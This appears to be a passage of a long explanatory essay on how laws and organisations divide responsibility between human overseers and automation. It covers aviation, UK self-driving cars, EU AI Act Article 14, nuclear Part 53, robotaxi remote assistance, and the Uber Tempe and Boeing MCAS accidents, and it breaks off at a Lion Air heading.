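A waterworks can write down its operator's duties, test her on them and keep her in practice. If the town still gets unsafe water, a court or regulator may have to decide who is responsible, and will apply the law as well as the waterworks' own list of duties. Laws on automation divide responsibility in very different ways. Three questions help to compare them: does the law state what the person must do, does it ensure that she has the means to do it, and who is responsible if she lacks them?

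### The pilot in command

Under section 91.3 of the US flight rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from other flight rules as far as necessary. The section doesn't mention automation, so it applies equally to a pilot flying by hand and one watching a computer fly.

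The pilot therefore knows what result she is responsible for, but section 91.3 doesn't specify how closely she should watch the autopilot or when she should disconnect it. She always has the legal authority to take over, but whether she has the information and practice to do so depends partly on separate rules for aircraft design and crew training. She remains responsible even if those rules fail to provide them, and even if a court also holds the airline or manufacturer liable.

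One argument for this arrangement is that a pilot who had to work out who was responsible for a fault before acting on it would lose time. In the 2026 talk reported by Aerospace America, Pritchett said that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and that pilots usually deal with it as routine work. Her remedies mostly concern the machine. She wants automation to announce what it is doing and why, and to explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp. Manufacturers could do this without changing who is responsible.

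### The user-in-charge

The UK has taken almost the opposite approach with self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A manufacturer therefore can't get a car authorised as self-driving if its driver must supervise the steering, as at SAE level 2.

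Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge* while an authorised feature is driving, and has immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. A company or individual called the *authorised self-driving entity* must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car breaks traffic law.

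According to the UK Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the user-in-charge must still be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. She does not have to watch the road. She may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off if she has to take over, but she may not use her phone.

The car issues a *transition demand* when she needs to take over. She then has a set period to respond, and her immunity lasts until it ends. The table shows how the rules would work with a ten-second period.

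| What happens | Does she have immunity? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light five seconds after the demand, before she has taken over | Yes |
| She takes over after six seconds, too late for any careful driver to avoid a collision that the car has set up | Yes |
| She ignores the demand, and the car is speeding after 15 seconds | Generally no |
| She ignores the demand, and the car breaches its own safety requirements by stopping dangerously in a fast lane | Yes |
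| She has tampered with the car so that it drives itself on a road where it has no authorisation | No |

Under the Act, the government's requirements must also ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand to take over and has enough time to respond. The car must drive safely in the meantime, alert the user again when that time ends, and remain safe if the user does nothing.

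How much time a driver needs to resume control is unsettled, and the Act gives no figure. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, while a draft regulation on automated driving would leave the manufacturer to justify its own figure. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked how safely drivers can resume control and whether they need special training. Its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, proposed safety principles for the cars but left the handover to other rules. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

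A user-in-charge who claims immunity in court must prove that the car was driving itself and that the transition period had not ended. She could hardly do this from memory, so her protection will depend on getting the car's data. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share such data.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit and essential services. An AI system that set the waterworks' chlorine dose would probably qualify, because its failure could endanger health. The *provider*, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

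- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They describe what overseers must be able to do, but not when they must do it, so a waterworks could comply with every item and still tell its operator only to "intervene if necessary". The deployer has to specify when overseers must act. According to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide from the compliance firm Compliance Kit, Article 26 requires deployers to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

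These requirements do not apply yet. Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private waterworks that installs an AI system in mid-2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

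The same amendment weakened companies' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Companies that break the high-risk rules, for example through poor design, can be fined. When an overseer misses an error that harms someone, though, who is to blame will depend on other laws and on what the employer told the overseer to do.

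### Nuclear plants under Part 53

The US rule that *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* described as a proposal is now final. The NRC affirmed the new Part 53 of its regulations on 25 March 2026, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that the rule took effect on 29 April. Part 53 is optional, so a company can still apply under the older rules. It may change, because the NRC is revising its regulations as a whole under an executive order.

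Section 53.730, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires applicants to describe how they will assign each safety function to people, automation, active or passive safety features, or the reactor's inherent characteristics. Applicants must also describe the roles and responsibilities of operators and automation in normal operation, emergencies and maintenance.

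The section is unusually specific about what operators need. It requires displays of trends as well as current values, a warning as the plant approaches its limits, and an automatic indication when someone has bypassed a safety system. Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from where they are. Someone with engineering expertise must be available to help when the procedures and training do not cover a situation. The NRC must approve the staffing plan and the training programmes before it grants an operating licence.

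If the operators lack these means, the applicant has failed to meet the rule and should not get its licence. This is the main difference from section 91.3, which takes effect once somebody is already flying. Operators still hold personal licences, so they remain responsible for their own conduct.

Part 53 also creates a duty that a designer might not have chosen. Under *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, another section of the rule, some plants qualify as "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which can deal with accidents without depending on operators. Even these must have enough licensed staff to monitor the reactors continually and keep somebody responsible for the plant at all times. At a plant designed to manage without her, the operator would be watching for very rare events, which Bainbridge thought people could not do well by eye.

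The quality of the NRC's review will matter as much as the wording. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* cites an evaluation that found the agency's existing guidance insufficient for some features of adaptive automation, including the conditions that trigger a change in the automation and the operator's changing role.

### Blame for the person with least control

| Law | What it tells the person | How she gets the means | Who answers if she lacks them |
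|---|---|---|---|
| US section 91.3 | The result she is responsible for | Through other rules on design and training | The pilot, possibly with the airline or manufacturer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | When she may stop watching and when she must drive | Through requirements on the car | The self-driving entity answers to the regulator, but the user may answer once the transition period ends |
| EU Article 14 | Very little, since the duties fall on companies | From the provider and deployer | The companies may pay fines, while other law settles blame for harm |
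| US Part 53 | What the plant's approved plans set out | From the plant, with NRC review before licensing | The applicant or licence holder, and operators for their own conduct |

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* describes what can go wrong in the last column. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

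One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. It would be unfair to judge the operators as if they had known the valve was open. Part 53 requires a direct indication of whether such valves are open or closed.

Woods's double bind is the difficulty an operator faces before deciding, while Elish's term describes how others treat her afterwards. Pilots are the most exposed, because under Section 91.3 they are responsible however well or badly the automation informs them. The UK Act gives the user-in-charge immunity while the car drives, but too short a transition period would make her responsible before she has understood the traffic. People supervising test cars have no such immunity, and prosecutors charged the person in the driving seat after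 the 2018 Uber crash.

People can also use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse too much. On Air France 447, another of Elish's cases, the displays were misleading and the crew had gaps in their training, but the pilot's inputs also took the plane into the stall. To decide whether blame is fair, an investigator has to ask what a competent person could have done with the same information in the same time. The UK Act applies a similar test after a handover, comparing the driver with a "careful and competent driver in the circumstances".

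### Green's objection and the case for a named human

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people generally cannot do the oversight such policies expect of them, so the requirement gives the public false reassurance. That reassurance can legitimise a flawed system that an agency would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and the requirement shifts blame to the official overseeing the system. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

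Good evidence supports his doubts about people's performance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions, and sometimes made them worse or less fair, even though the people formally made each one. The trials in which doctors followed planted errors also support him. But some results are easy to check, so his objection should not apply to every oversight rule.

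*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Article 14 on similar grounds. It argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and notice fewer failures, and that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The post is wrong that the current text doesn't acknowledge them, since the text mentions automation bias. Its claim that Article 14 doesn't seriously address them is stronger, because the text only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and the Pakistani trial suggests that awareness is not enough.

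Defenders of human oversight can reply that a person does more than catch errors in advance. If a benefits office refuses someone's claim, the claimant can ask a named official for reasons and give her facts that the software never received. She can reverse the decision, and a court can question her about it. When the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a fully automated decision with serious effects, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

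Appeals avoid part of the vigilance problem, because the claimant points out the bad decision and the official doesn't have to spot it among 500 good ones. However, the official sees only the errors that people notice and have the energy to contest. Appeals also do little for someone a machine has already injured, so they can't replace a working alarm or a safe shutdown.

The person named as responsible need not be the operator either. The UK Act allows the government to require a self-driving entity to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the regulator. A nominated executive can change how the company reports problems, which the person in the driving seat cannot. Naming an official as responsible without giving them the power to reverse decisions would preserve only the appearance of accountability, and Green's objection would apply in full.

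### Taking part in a decision and correcting it

Laws often refer to a "human in the loop" without making clear what the human does. Baum and Laux propose classifying this involvement by what would happen without the person. Involvement is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. It is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them.

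On the ten-level scale of automation, the operator's role changes between level 5, where she has to approve the dose, and level 6, where she can only veto it. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch.

A person can correct an automated system by setting limits beforehand, watching and intervening before a decision takes effect, or reviewing past decisions to improve future ones. A self-driving car may brake too quickly for anyone to intervene, but a person can still adjust in advance how readily it brakes. A law could make that person responsible for the settings, but requiring them to supervise emergency braking as it happens would impose an impossible duty.

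The distinction also reveals a weakness in counting human approvals. The GDPR restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many people read this as requiring a human to take part in each one. An official who clicks "approve" on everything may satisfy that reading without checking anything. Baum and Laux reserve the term *human overseer* for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. By this standard, an overseer who examines a few decisions properly may protect people better than someone who has to approve them all.

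Baum and Laux argue that oversight is always corrective, but Article 14, the EU's article on oversight, also includes a check that must come before action. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Baum and Laux can accommodate this rule, since they accept that one person may have both roles and that the classification depends on where a process begins and ends. A regulator applying their distinction would first have to settle those boundaries.

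Combining the roles makes the check less independent, because the person checking a decision also helped to make it. Baum and Laux suggest having another person review patterns across many decisions, or showing the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They also warn that long use of a system can change how a person thinks. A doctor who has learned to recognise danger from an intensive-care warning system may override it confidently and still miss the dangers it misses.

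### Testing compliance

A regulator can confirm quite easily that an organisation has named an overseer, but it is harder to find out whether that person reduces the risk. Baum and Laux point out that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and that how well oversight works depends on the technology, the person and the setting together. A checklist takes little effort, but an arrangement can satisfy it and still not work.

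| Article 14 ability | Quick check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | She has read the manual | She may not recognise a limit when the system reaches it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She has attended a course | She may still follow bad advice |
| Override the output | The screen has an override option | Her manager may penalise her for the delay |
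| Stop the system | The stop button works | She may not know when to press it |

An experiment would give better evidence. To be 95% confident that an overseer catches at least 90% of errors, a regulator would need to test her on at least 29 planted errors, even if she caught every one, because an overseer who caught exactly 90% would catch 29 in a row about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The planted errors would have to be far more common than real ones, as in the waterworks' simulator test, so she would probably do better than in her normal work.

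The result would also apply only to that person, that version of the software and those working conditions. This complicates Article 14, because the provider designs the system before selling it, while the deployer decides how many cases the overseer handles an hour. A provider could test its product with rested volunteers and get better results than any busy office would.

The nuclear industry handles this partly by examining operators, and Part 53 provides for simulators in those examinations. Such examinations are practical when a plant has a small licensed staff. An employer with hundreds of people checking AI output could insert known errors in a sample of their normal work, report the share they caught, and repeat the test after any major change to the software or the workload. The regulator would still have to decide what share is acceptable, and should do so before seeing the results.

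## Seeing how workers fill the gaps in practice

Planted errors can show how well an overseer performs her documented duties. She probably also does undocumented work, such as reminding a colleague about an alarm or keeping her own record of settings that cause trouble. If the designer doesn't know about this work, the next round of automation may remove it by accident.

In 2000 Wright, Dearden and Fields published a paper that approached function allocation through studies of work practice, or how people actually do a job. Dearden's *Allocation of Function in early systems design* lists it with other research on the first design decisions for large automated systems, which may come years before there is a prototype to test. But if people already do the job by other means, designers can watch them from the start. According to *Workplace Studies*, experiments are a poor substitute because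 watching individuals carry out set tasks doesn't show developers enough about how work happens naturally.

### An ambulance control room

*The Interactional Affordances of Technology*, by Martin, Bowers and Wastell, describes a study of the control room of an ambulance service that covered about 2.5 million people in a large UK city region. The researchers spent about 40 person-days there between April and October 1996, at quiet and busy times. They sat beside the staff, watched them work and sometimes asked them to explain what they were doing. The paper concentrates on four dispatchers, who each covered one area, and two supervisors, who oversaw the whole region.

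Officially, a dispatcher assigned an ambulance to each incident. The computer located the address, listed the nearest ambulances and marked the nearest free one in blue. Dispatchers often accepted this suggestion, but Martin and colleagues thought it would be "negligent" to do so without considering other factors. If the nearest ambulance was the last one in its area, sending it could mean that help reached the next patient there too late. The crew might be due a meal break, be near the end of a shift, or have just come from a harrowing accident. An ambulance that was close in a straight line might be on the wrong side of a motorway.

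Some of this information came only from conversations between dispatchers and crews. Dispatchers usually sent instructions to a small screen in the ambulance and used the voice radio mostly to discuss meal breaks. Crews and dispatchers would argue over how serious an overdue break was.

The staff also watched each other's work. One supervisor told a dispatcher whose back was turned, "I've got that Moss-way job", and she acknowledged with a glance that he had taken an incident off her list. Another time, a crew couldn't find a route to a road accident, so their dispatcher nudged the dispatcher beside her. A third dispatcher and a supervisor joined them over a street atlas, and the second dispatcher then took over the call. This was teamwork as the earlier duty lists used the term, but the work moved between people too freely for a list to assign each part to one person. The staff considered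 this normal, and anyone who ignored colleagues in difficulty could expect a reprimand.

If the service had automated only the listed task, with the computer always sending the nearest free ambulance, it would have lost the dispatchers' judgement about the next emergency, their knowledge of the crews, and the colleagues who noticed mistakes. The loss would have been greatest on a busy night, when meal breaks, shift changes and gaps in cover all needed attention at once.

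Martin and colleagues doubted that automatic dispatch was feasible because they thought the list of things a dispatcher might have to consider was endless, and because people often decided how much each one mattered by discussing it. The first reason is weaker today, because a program can take account of traffic, equipment and shift times. The second is harder to answer, since a program would need a way to find out that a crew wasn't fit to handle another bad accident. The researchers were willing to consider more advanced software as long as staff could reject its recommendations.

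The study covered one control room, which regularly beat its response targets. It didn't count how often dispatchers rejected the computer's choice or compare their results with automatic dispatch. It is good evidence that the unlisted work existed, but it can't show how much time that work saved.

### What adaptations reveal

A *workaround* is a way of getting the job done despite the system. The ambulance service had a large computer map of its vehicles, which the manufacturers promoted as a leading feature. The dispatchers usually had it turned away from them, and one of its main uses was to impress visitors. The map showed only part of the region at a time, whereas a plain list grouped by station showed every ambulance at once. The workaround was evidence that the map didn't suit the dispatchers' decisions, and a manager who ordered them to use it would have slowed their work.

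Operators' reasons for switching the automation off are harder to interpret. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless management was present. She connected this with the importance of skill. Skilled operators know they can take over, while those who only monitor have a "very boring but very responsible" job. She cited a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues that linked a controllable process and varied activities to a stronger feeling of achievement.

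The operators may also have distrusted the controller or wanted something to do. These explanations call for different remedies. Managers could schedule periods of manual control for operators who want practice, but if the controller works badly at night, the engineers need to repair it. When a manager stays in the building, the operators leave the automation on, but this doesn't show why they wanted it off.

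Workers may also divide the monitoring among themselves, as the ambulance staff did. The official allocation left this monitoring out, and it depends on things a designer could easily remove. Staff complained about the shouting at busy times, but they also learned from it what their colleagues were doing. They couldn't rearrange their screens, so a supervisor could read any dispatcher's screen at a glance. A quieter room with personalised displays might have been less safe, even if staff found it more pleasant.

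The dispatchers kept personal notepads too. A private note usually means someone needs information that the system doesn't store or doesn't show at the right moment. If the waterworks operator keeps a card of chlorine doses that worked after heavy rain, her replacement on the next shift may not know it exists.

A worker's adaptation is evidence of a gap, but it isn't necessarily a good solution. For example, an operator who mutes a nuisance alarm is responding to a real problem but may create a worse one.

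### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, have no driver to make such adaptations on the spot. In an ambiguous situation, the car can send a question to an assistant in an office. According to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed to a US Senate committee on 4 February 2026 that Waymo's cars do this and said some of the assistants were in the Philippines. In letters to Senator Edward Markey over the next two months, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described what their assistants may do.

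Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's assistants don't continuously monitor any car. They answer a question, usually within seconds, and return to a pool to wait for the next. The questions range from whether a car is empty or clean to how it should get round an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and according to Waymo's letter, most requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. A more senior team deals with collisions, police and towing.

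All seven companies say the automated system does the driving in normal operation. Tesla lets an assistant drive the car remotely as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo rules out remote driving, but a specially trained assistant can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

An assistant can greatly affect the driving without touching the controls. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed it too, and there were no crashes.

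Waymo's car was driving by the company's definition, but a person made the decisive judgement. The car's ability to reject advice gives limited protection here. It can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is less able to correct a wrong answer to a question it couldn't settle itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the questions of whether this assistant had a US driving licence and whether they received outdated images. The assistant was in Michigan, which rules out the overseas centres as the cause. An investigator would also want to know what the assistant could see and how long they looked.

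Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars for each assistant. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 by October. The ratio is a poor measure of workload because some cars are parked and some may need far more help than others. The number of requests would be more informative, but Senator Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. It also found no federal standards for this work. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Markey asked the national road safety regulator to investigate.

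### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

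SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a public hearing, describes the consequences more fully. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo and in one case waited almost an hour.

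Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 8,400 an hour. If 3,000 cars each send two requests an hour, the assistants receive 6,000 and can keep up. If a power cut doubles that to 12,000, then after an hour 3,600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait about 26 minutes. A staffing plan based on ordinary days relies on cars needing help at different times, but a power cut affects them all at once.

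Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the backlog, since Waymo had designed the cars to ask for confirmation and wait. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when the service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages, but the fleet then became too large for them.

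Even with more assistants, answering each car separately may not have been enough. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have needed to move particular cars first. The ambulance supervisors could see their whole region on a shared screen and step in where a dispatcher was struggling. An assistant who answers one car's question and then returns to the pool can't easily do the same.

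Several companies rely on the car to reach a safe state if no assistant replies. Stopping may protect the passenger, but hundreds of stopped cars can still endanger people who need an ambulance. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which deals with the problem before the cars stop. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also introduced a system for ranking urgent problems.

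### Work that went with the driver

The power cut also showed that nobody had clearly taken over some of the taxi driver's duties. A driver moves the taxi if a fire engine needs to pass, for example. In San Francisco, emergency workers moved at least two of the robotaxis themselves, and the city and Waymo later agreed that this reliance on emergency workers had gone too far.

Drivers also have less dramatic duties, such as waking a passenger who has fallen asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* (King, 2026) reports that passengers behave worse without a driver to deter them, and that depot staff have to clean up. After a robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant did take over the driver's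 duty to get help. The NTSB found that the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

California now assigns some of this work by law. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that police can cite the company for a car's traffic violations. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set training standards for remote assistants and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. The 30-second limit is easy to check, but a company could meet it and still take an hour to move the car. The reports would be more useful if they included how long each car blocked the road.

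### Observing a job and revising the list

A company can look for unlisted work before an emergency exposes it. *Doing Workplace Studies* recommends attention to what people do in real time, and the study need not take 40 days. Rouncefield, Viller and colleagues (1995), in *Working with "Constant Interruption"*, used what they called a "quick and dirty" study to examine a small office. The following procedure adapts the ambulance researchers' methods:

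1. *Choose the observer and the shifts.* The observer should not be the operators' manager, because people may work differently in front of one, as they did at Bainbridge's plant. Include quiet and busy periods, a night, and a change of shift.
2. *Sit beside people and record what they do.* Note the phone calls, the questions to colleagues and the glances at other screens. Ask for explanations when the work is slow.
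3. *Look for traces.* Notepads, labels on switches, muted alarms and unused displays all deserve a question.
4. *Compare the notes with the duty list.* Mark the work that nobody listed and the listed duties that nobody performs.
5. *Find the reason for each difference.* Then change the machine, the rule, the staffing or the list.
6. *Test a surge.* An ordinary week may not include one, so study past incidents and run a drill in which many requests arrive together.
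7. *Show the operators the new list and set a date for the next visit.* Go back sooner if the number of machines grows or the software changes.

At the waterworks, the fifth step might produce these revisions.

| What the observer sees | What the list says | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps a card of doses that worked after heavy rain | Nothing | Put tested doses on the display, and name someone to update them |
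| One operator watches the chlorine while the other answers the phone | "Operators monitor the chlorine" | Show on the board who is watching |
| The night operator switches to manual dosing | "Dosing is automatic" | Ask why, then schedule practice or repair the controller |
| Nobody takes the morning sample when a lorry is unloading | "Take a sample every morning" | Move the delivery or give the sample to someone else |

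Some work varies too much to write down in detail. The ambulance service could hardly have listed every occasion when one dispatcher should help another, but it could have explicitly allowed staff to leave their own area for a few minutes, and kept the seats and screens where colleagues could see them.

The revised list is usually longer, because it includes work the operator was already doing without credit. If the duties no longer fit into a shift, the waterworks has to drop some of them or add another person.

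## Learning from accidents where the human's duty was unclear

Someone who observes operators for a few weeks will probably never see a serious accident. Accident investigators can often reconstruct a person's actions to within a fraction of a second, but they begin only after something has gone badly wrong. When reading their reports, it helps to ask what the organisation expected the person to do, where it wrote that down, what information and time the person had, and what the investigators concluded.

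### The Uber operator's duties

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental system was doing all the driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the car's only operator.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the duties in Uber's operating procedures. Operators had to watch the road and the system, take control in an emergency, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. A policy booklet banned phone use. Vasquez, the operator in the collision, had completed Uber's three-week training programme, which included practice on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians.

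Uber had written down more than many employers do, but it was less clear when the operator should take over. Uber expected her to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and not if the system had misidentified something. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, which would hardly have helped her tell the difference.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Event |
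|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes back to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It detects an imminent collision and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
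| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for jaywalking.

When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, Uber's system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and intended it to prevent violent braking for false alarms, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, and in this case it was too late.

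The car could brake harder than Uber's system allowed. Police tests found that it could slow at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, by a rough calculation, it could have stopped from 43 mph in about 68 feet, and it had about 74 feet left when the suppression began. Brakes take time to reach full force, so a collision was probably unavoidable by then, but it could have been much slower.

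Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over, while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez started her training as the second operator and switched to working alone on 25 October. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car.

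The NTSB accepted that the tablet made recording easier, but pointed out that the remaining operator still had more to do. There was also no longer a second person in the car who might notice a hazard or remind her of her duties.

Vasquez was not doing the job as Uber had described it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

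The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. An attentive person supervising the automation would probably have had less time, having first to decide that the car would not avoid Herzberg on its own.

### The investigators' findings and the prosecution

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

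Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had looked at her videos.

The NTSB investigates accidents to improve safety and leaves legal blame to the courts. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

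Uber resumed testing in December 2018, again with two operators in each car, and with a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also removed the action suppression, kept Volvo's braking on and limited the cars to 25 mph.

### What MCAS did and what pilots knew

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, if a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and one sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel,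 but MCAS started again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later.

One faulty sensor could repeatedly trigger MCAS, an automatic stabiliser control on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing expected pilots to treat this as a *runaway stabiliser*, an older fault with an established procedure. The procedure was to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, flip two cutout switches and adjust the stabiliser by hand.

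The handbook contained this procedure, so the pilots' duty was written down. But because Boeing had not told them about MCAS before the first crash, they had to work out for themselves that the procedure applied.

### The response Boeing assumed

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow the procedure from memory. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots could deal with a malfunction correctly within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* traces the three-second figure to FAA guidance.

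On this basis Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Pilots tried it in a simulator, but Boeing reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and not the sensor fault that might cause it, so the pilots got none of the other alerts that the fault would set off.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

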